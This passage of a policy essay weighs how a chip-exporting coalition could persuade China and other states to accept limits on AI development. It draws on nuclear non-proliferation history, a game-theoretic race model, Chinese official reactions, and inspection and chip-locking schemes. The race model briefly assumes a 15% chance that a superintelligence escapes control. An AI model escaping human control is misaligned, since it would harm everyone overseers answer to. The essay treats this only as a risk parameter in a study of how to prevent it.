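Withholding chips is a weaker penalty than Nordhaus's tariff in two respects. The tariff applies to everything a non-member exports, so a non-member cannot escape it by learning to make a particular product at home. And a modest tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it, whereas a chip ban costs ASML and Nvidia sales. Chip suppliers therefore lack the motive that club members have to keep punishing outsiders. A coalition could add a tariff on non-members' goods to its chip controls, but that would invite retaliation. Nordhaus assumed that non-members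 would not retaliate, and China's restrictions on rare earths in 2025 show that this assumption would be unsafe here.

Governments have not tried the full design. The G7 countries set up a Climate Club in 2022 but left out the tariff, so the evidence that a penalty would bring outsiders in still comes from a simulation.

### Nuclear supply in return for inspections

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they may share in civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and then tested one.

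Belfield's plan copies this bargain most closely, since a state would have to accept oversight to import chips. Such a bargain can go wrong, as it did in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but until 1992 the group did not require buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those they had built themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be to inspect every large data centre in a member state, including those that run Chinese or domestic chips.

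In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under international safeguards, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. A coalition for AI restraint would also be tempted to exempt states it wanted as partners, and each exemption would make its threat to withhold chips less believable to the next state.

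Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than chip inspectors would. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon typically needs about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. But the same AI chip can process a hospital's queries and train a dangerous model on the same day.

The treaty also let five states, including China, keep their nuclear weapons. Most others accepted this because they didn't want a bomb, or had an ally with one. An AI agreement that preserved the American lead would put China among the states that give something up. Salib thinks China would refuse any deal that made its second place permanent.

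### What the race model shows

Sinha's criticism of Amodei draws on a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), in which a follower may sprint to overtake a leader that pauses. Sinha says the paper finds that the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. The paper does not quite find this, although its equations suggest something similar.

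Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses whether to pause or to race. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control and ruins everyone. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They express the cost of that ruin, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, so at C = 2 a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard does better by pausing too only when

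C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × P − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r is the 15% risk. σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states behave alike, and it rises as the gap between them widens.

In the first case Roussel and colleagues plot, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the two states are level, P is 0.5 and the laggard pauses once C reaches about 1.6. If the laggard is very far behind, P is close to 1 and C has to reach about 4.2. So the further behind the laggard is, the more it has to fear catastrophe before it will pause.

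The reason is that racing gives a weak laggard more extra chance of victory for each point of risk:

| Position of the laggard | Chance of winning if it pauses | Chance of winning if it races | Chance of catastrophe if it races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the frontrunner | 50% | 82% | 12% |
| Far behind | 2% | 8% | 1.3% |

A laggard level with the leader gains 32 percentage points in its chance of winning for 12 points of risk, or about 2.6 points of chance per point of risk. A laggard far behind gains about 6.4 points for 1.3 points of risk, or roughly 5 per point.

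Sinha's claim is therefore an inference from the model. The model has no variable for chip supply, because its capability gap combines computing power with research progress, GDP and other factors. The follower's fear also cannot rise separately from the leader's, because the same C applies to both states and the paper leaves differing beliefs to future work. But if cutting China's chip supply widens the gap, China becomes less willing to pause under the formula.

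Amodei could reply that, in the last column of the same table, where China races regardless, catastrophe is about a tenth as likely when China is far behind as when it is level. In this model, chip controls are a good way to contain a rival that won't stop racing, even though they are a poor way to persuade it to stop.

Outsiders are easier to persuade when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the distant laggard pauses once C reaches about 2.6. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could lower W, which supports O'Keefe's approach. Sinha notes that American officials have been doing the opposite by insisting that whoever wins AI wins everything.

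The model has not been peer reviewed and leaves out a great deal. The two states choose once, at the same time, and the frontrunner cannot offer the laggard anything in return for pausing, so the model can't show whether chips would work as a reward.

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about fear. A greater fear of ruin does not make either player more willing to wait, because the loss from ruin is the same for both and cancels out when each compares its options. The two models differ over whether restraint reduces the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes a safe outcome more likely. But if a government believes that its rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, stopping would lose it the race without making it any safer. R is then zero, and frightening evidence about AI would not change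 the government's decision unless it also believed that the rival would stop.

### Beijing's response to Amodei

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay two days after it appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times, and the ministry said all parties should work together. The commerce ministry separately dismissed American accusations that Chinese companies had maliciously distilled American models, and accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

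An editorial in the state-run Global Times went further, arguing that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic*. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), called the essay contradictory because Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspects a commercial motive because cheap Chinese models compete with Anthropic's.

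None of these officials or commentators rejected mutual limits. Two weeks earlier, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which often signals official thinking, had even set a condition for talks. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account wanted the United States to prove first that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Both sides would also have to agree on what counts as a security threat and what is only technological competition.

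Beijing's demand for proof may have been a pretext for delay, and the two governments held talks on AI in September without it being met. But allied restraint could meet the demand. A binding American law would be much better proof than a voluntary accord, and Beijing's response would show whether it meant what it said.

### Withheld chips as a reward

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that Beijing has an obvious question: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The underlying objection is that Washington cannot withhold chips from China to preserve its lead and also offer them as a reward.

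The objection is right about the same chips at the same time, but a coalition could change when it sells the chips, what they can do, or what it offers instead.

Washington could promise to allow chip sales to China once China accepts the same limits and lets inspectors in. The threat that Salib recommends would require such a promise. It fails if Beijing doubts that Washington would keep it, and two years of changing rules on Nvidia's chips give Beijing reason to.

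The coalition could sell computing power that is useful for running finished models but not for training large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this with existing technology. Engineers would connect, for example, 128 chips with fast links to one another but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train a model together. Chinese hospitals and factories could then use AI widely while the United States kept its lead in training.

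The division is imperfect because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks many times, which takes the same kind of computing as serving customers. Chips that run finished models could also run AI systems that do research. This kind of reward would therefore shorten the American lead somewhat, though by much less than unrestricted sales would.

**No chips at all.** Amodei argues that China should get no chips, which makes both A and the added dependence zero for China. China then joins only if R exceeds G. The controls could still help if they made China expect so little from racing that G fell below R, which is roughly what Amodei hopes a wider lead will do. The model of Roussel and colleagues gives some reason to expect the opposite.

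The objection is therefore a serious problem for Amodei's plan as a way to win China over. Belfield's plan and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft largely avoid it because they would let a compliant China have chips, which would mean giving up the American lead. The objection barely applies to Brazil, since Brazilian data centres would not threaten that lead as long as the coalition could stop them from renting or reselling chips to China.

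### What inspectors would need to check

Before a state joins, the coalition needs to know how many AI chips it has and where they are. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin this work immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread a training run over many small sites.

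Remote location checks would be less intrusive but are not ready. They rely on a secret digital key stored inside each chip, and a government that extracted the key could put it in another device to make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Governments have laboratories and budgets that ordinary smugglers lack, so a check that catches smugglers may not be secure enough for a treaty.

Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. One method resembles a financial audit. A data centre records every job its chips run, and inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs on computers both sides trust to check that the results match. Inspectors can leave some jobs unexplained, as long as they show that those jobs used too few chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

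A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Belfield's threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours. That would occupy the whole data centre for almost ten months, and inspectors would be very unlikely to miss it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ceiling, takes only about 700,000 chip-hours. An operator could hide it in a tenth of one month's work, or in 1% of the work over ten months, so to detect it, inspectors would need to account for nearly everything the data centre did.

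A strict limit is therefore harder to get outsiders to accept and harder to verify. It may still be necessary if dangerous models need little computing power.

Most of the technical methods Scher and Thiergart examined in 2024 still needed years of research. They argue that physical access can often make up for this. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would also help, because a large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. But inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, so a government would want to know who employed them. Beijing's condition suggests that it would demand the same access to American data centres, which the companies' current agreements with outside evaluators do not provide.

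Rewarding many states with chips also makes inspection harder. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls simplify monitoring by keeping chips in a few countries. If 50 governments each receive 100,000 chips for joining, inspectors have to watch 5 million chips in 50 countries, and one corrupt ministry could let some disappear. Selling cloud access from a few inspected data centres would be much easier to supervise, but those states would value it less.

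### A state that joins, builds a chip industry and leaves

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when it hoped to get Soviet power reactors. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. A state could treat an AI agreement the same way, accepting inspections while it needed foreign technology and leaving once it didn't.

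Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another, but they could not count on approval to buy chipmaking tools. This is because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them long after its owner has left the agreement. Inspectors would also monitor chip production, starting with high-bandwidth memory, processor dies and packaging.

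The rule makes sense for India or Brazil, which would need many years and a great deal of foreign equipment to build an advanced chip industry. It would leave such a state with a stockpile that loses value quickly. But it comes too late for China, which already has factories and is developing its own tools. As a member, China would want EUV machines more than almost anything else the coalition could offer. Refusing them would make membership less attractive. Supplying them would give China the means to leave, though the coalition could partly protect itself by keeping control of servicing and spare parts.

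Even a shrinking stockpile could be dangerous. If India withdrew with 200,000 H100s, those chips would fall behind newer ones, but they could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in under four hours. The chips a state keeps when it withdraws matter almost as much as its factories to an agreement that limits what anyone may train.

A state has more reason to break an agreement if the others will be slow to notice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth more, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the others respond at once, the first state to break the agreement has about an even chance of winning, so breaking it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, less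 than keeping it. If slow detection raises that chance to 90%, breaking it is worth 1.44. Breaking the agreement is worth more than keeping it when the chance of winning is above about 63%. Good inspection therefore helps to keep states in the agreement as well as to detect cheating.

The coalition could also make it harder for a country to leave the agreement with a supply of working chips. It could deliver chips in yearly batches, or fit them with a secure processor that stops them from working unless the coalition renews a licence. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of such a processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. An enclosure around the processor could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

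Each of these safeguards makes the member more dependent. In the first example, the state with s = 0.2 compared 11 with 9 and joined. If remote locks raised D from 2 to 5, it would compare 11 with 12 and refuse. A government that remembered Washington's policy reversals might reasonably fear that a future president would switch off its hospitals' computers during a trade dispute.

The coalition could reduce that fear by sharing control of the locks. For example, it could forbid anyone to disable a member's chips until inspectors had reported a violation and the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had all agreed. This would fit Chatham House's advice that no single actor should control every layer of an AI system. But it would slow the response to a real violation, and Washington would have to give up the power to act alone.
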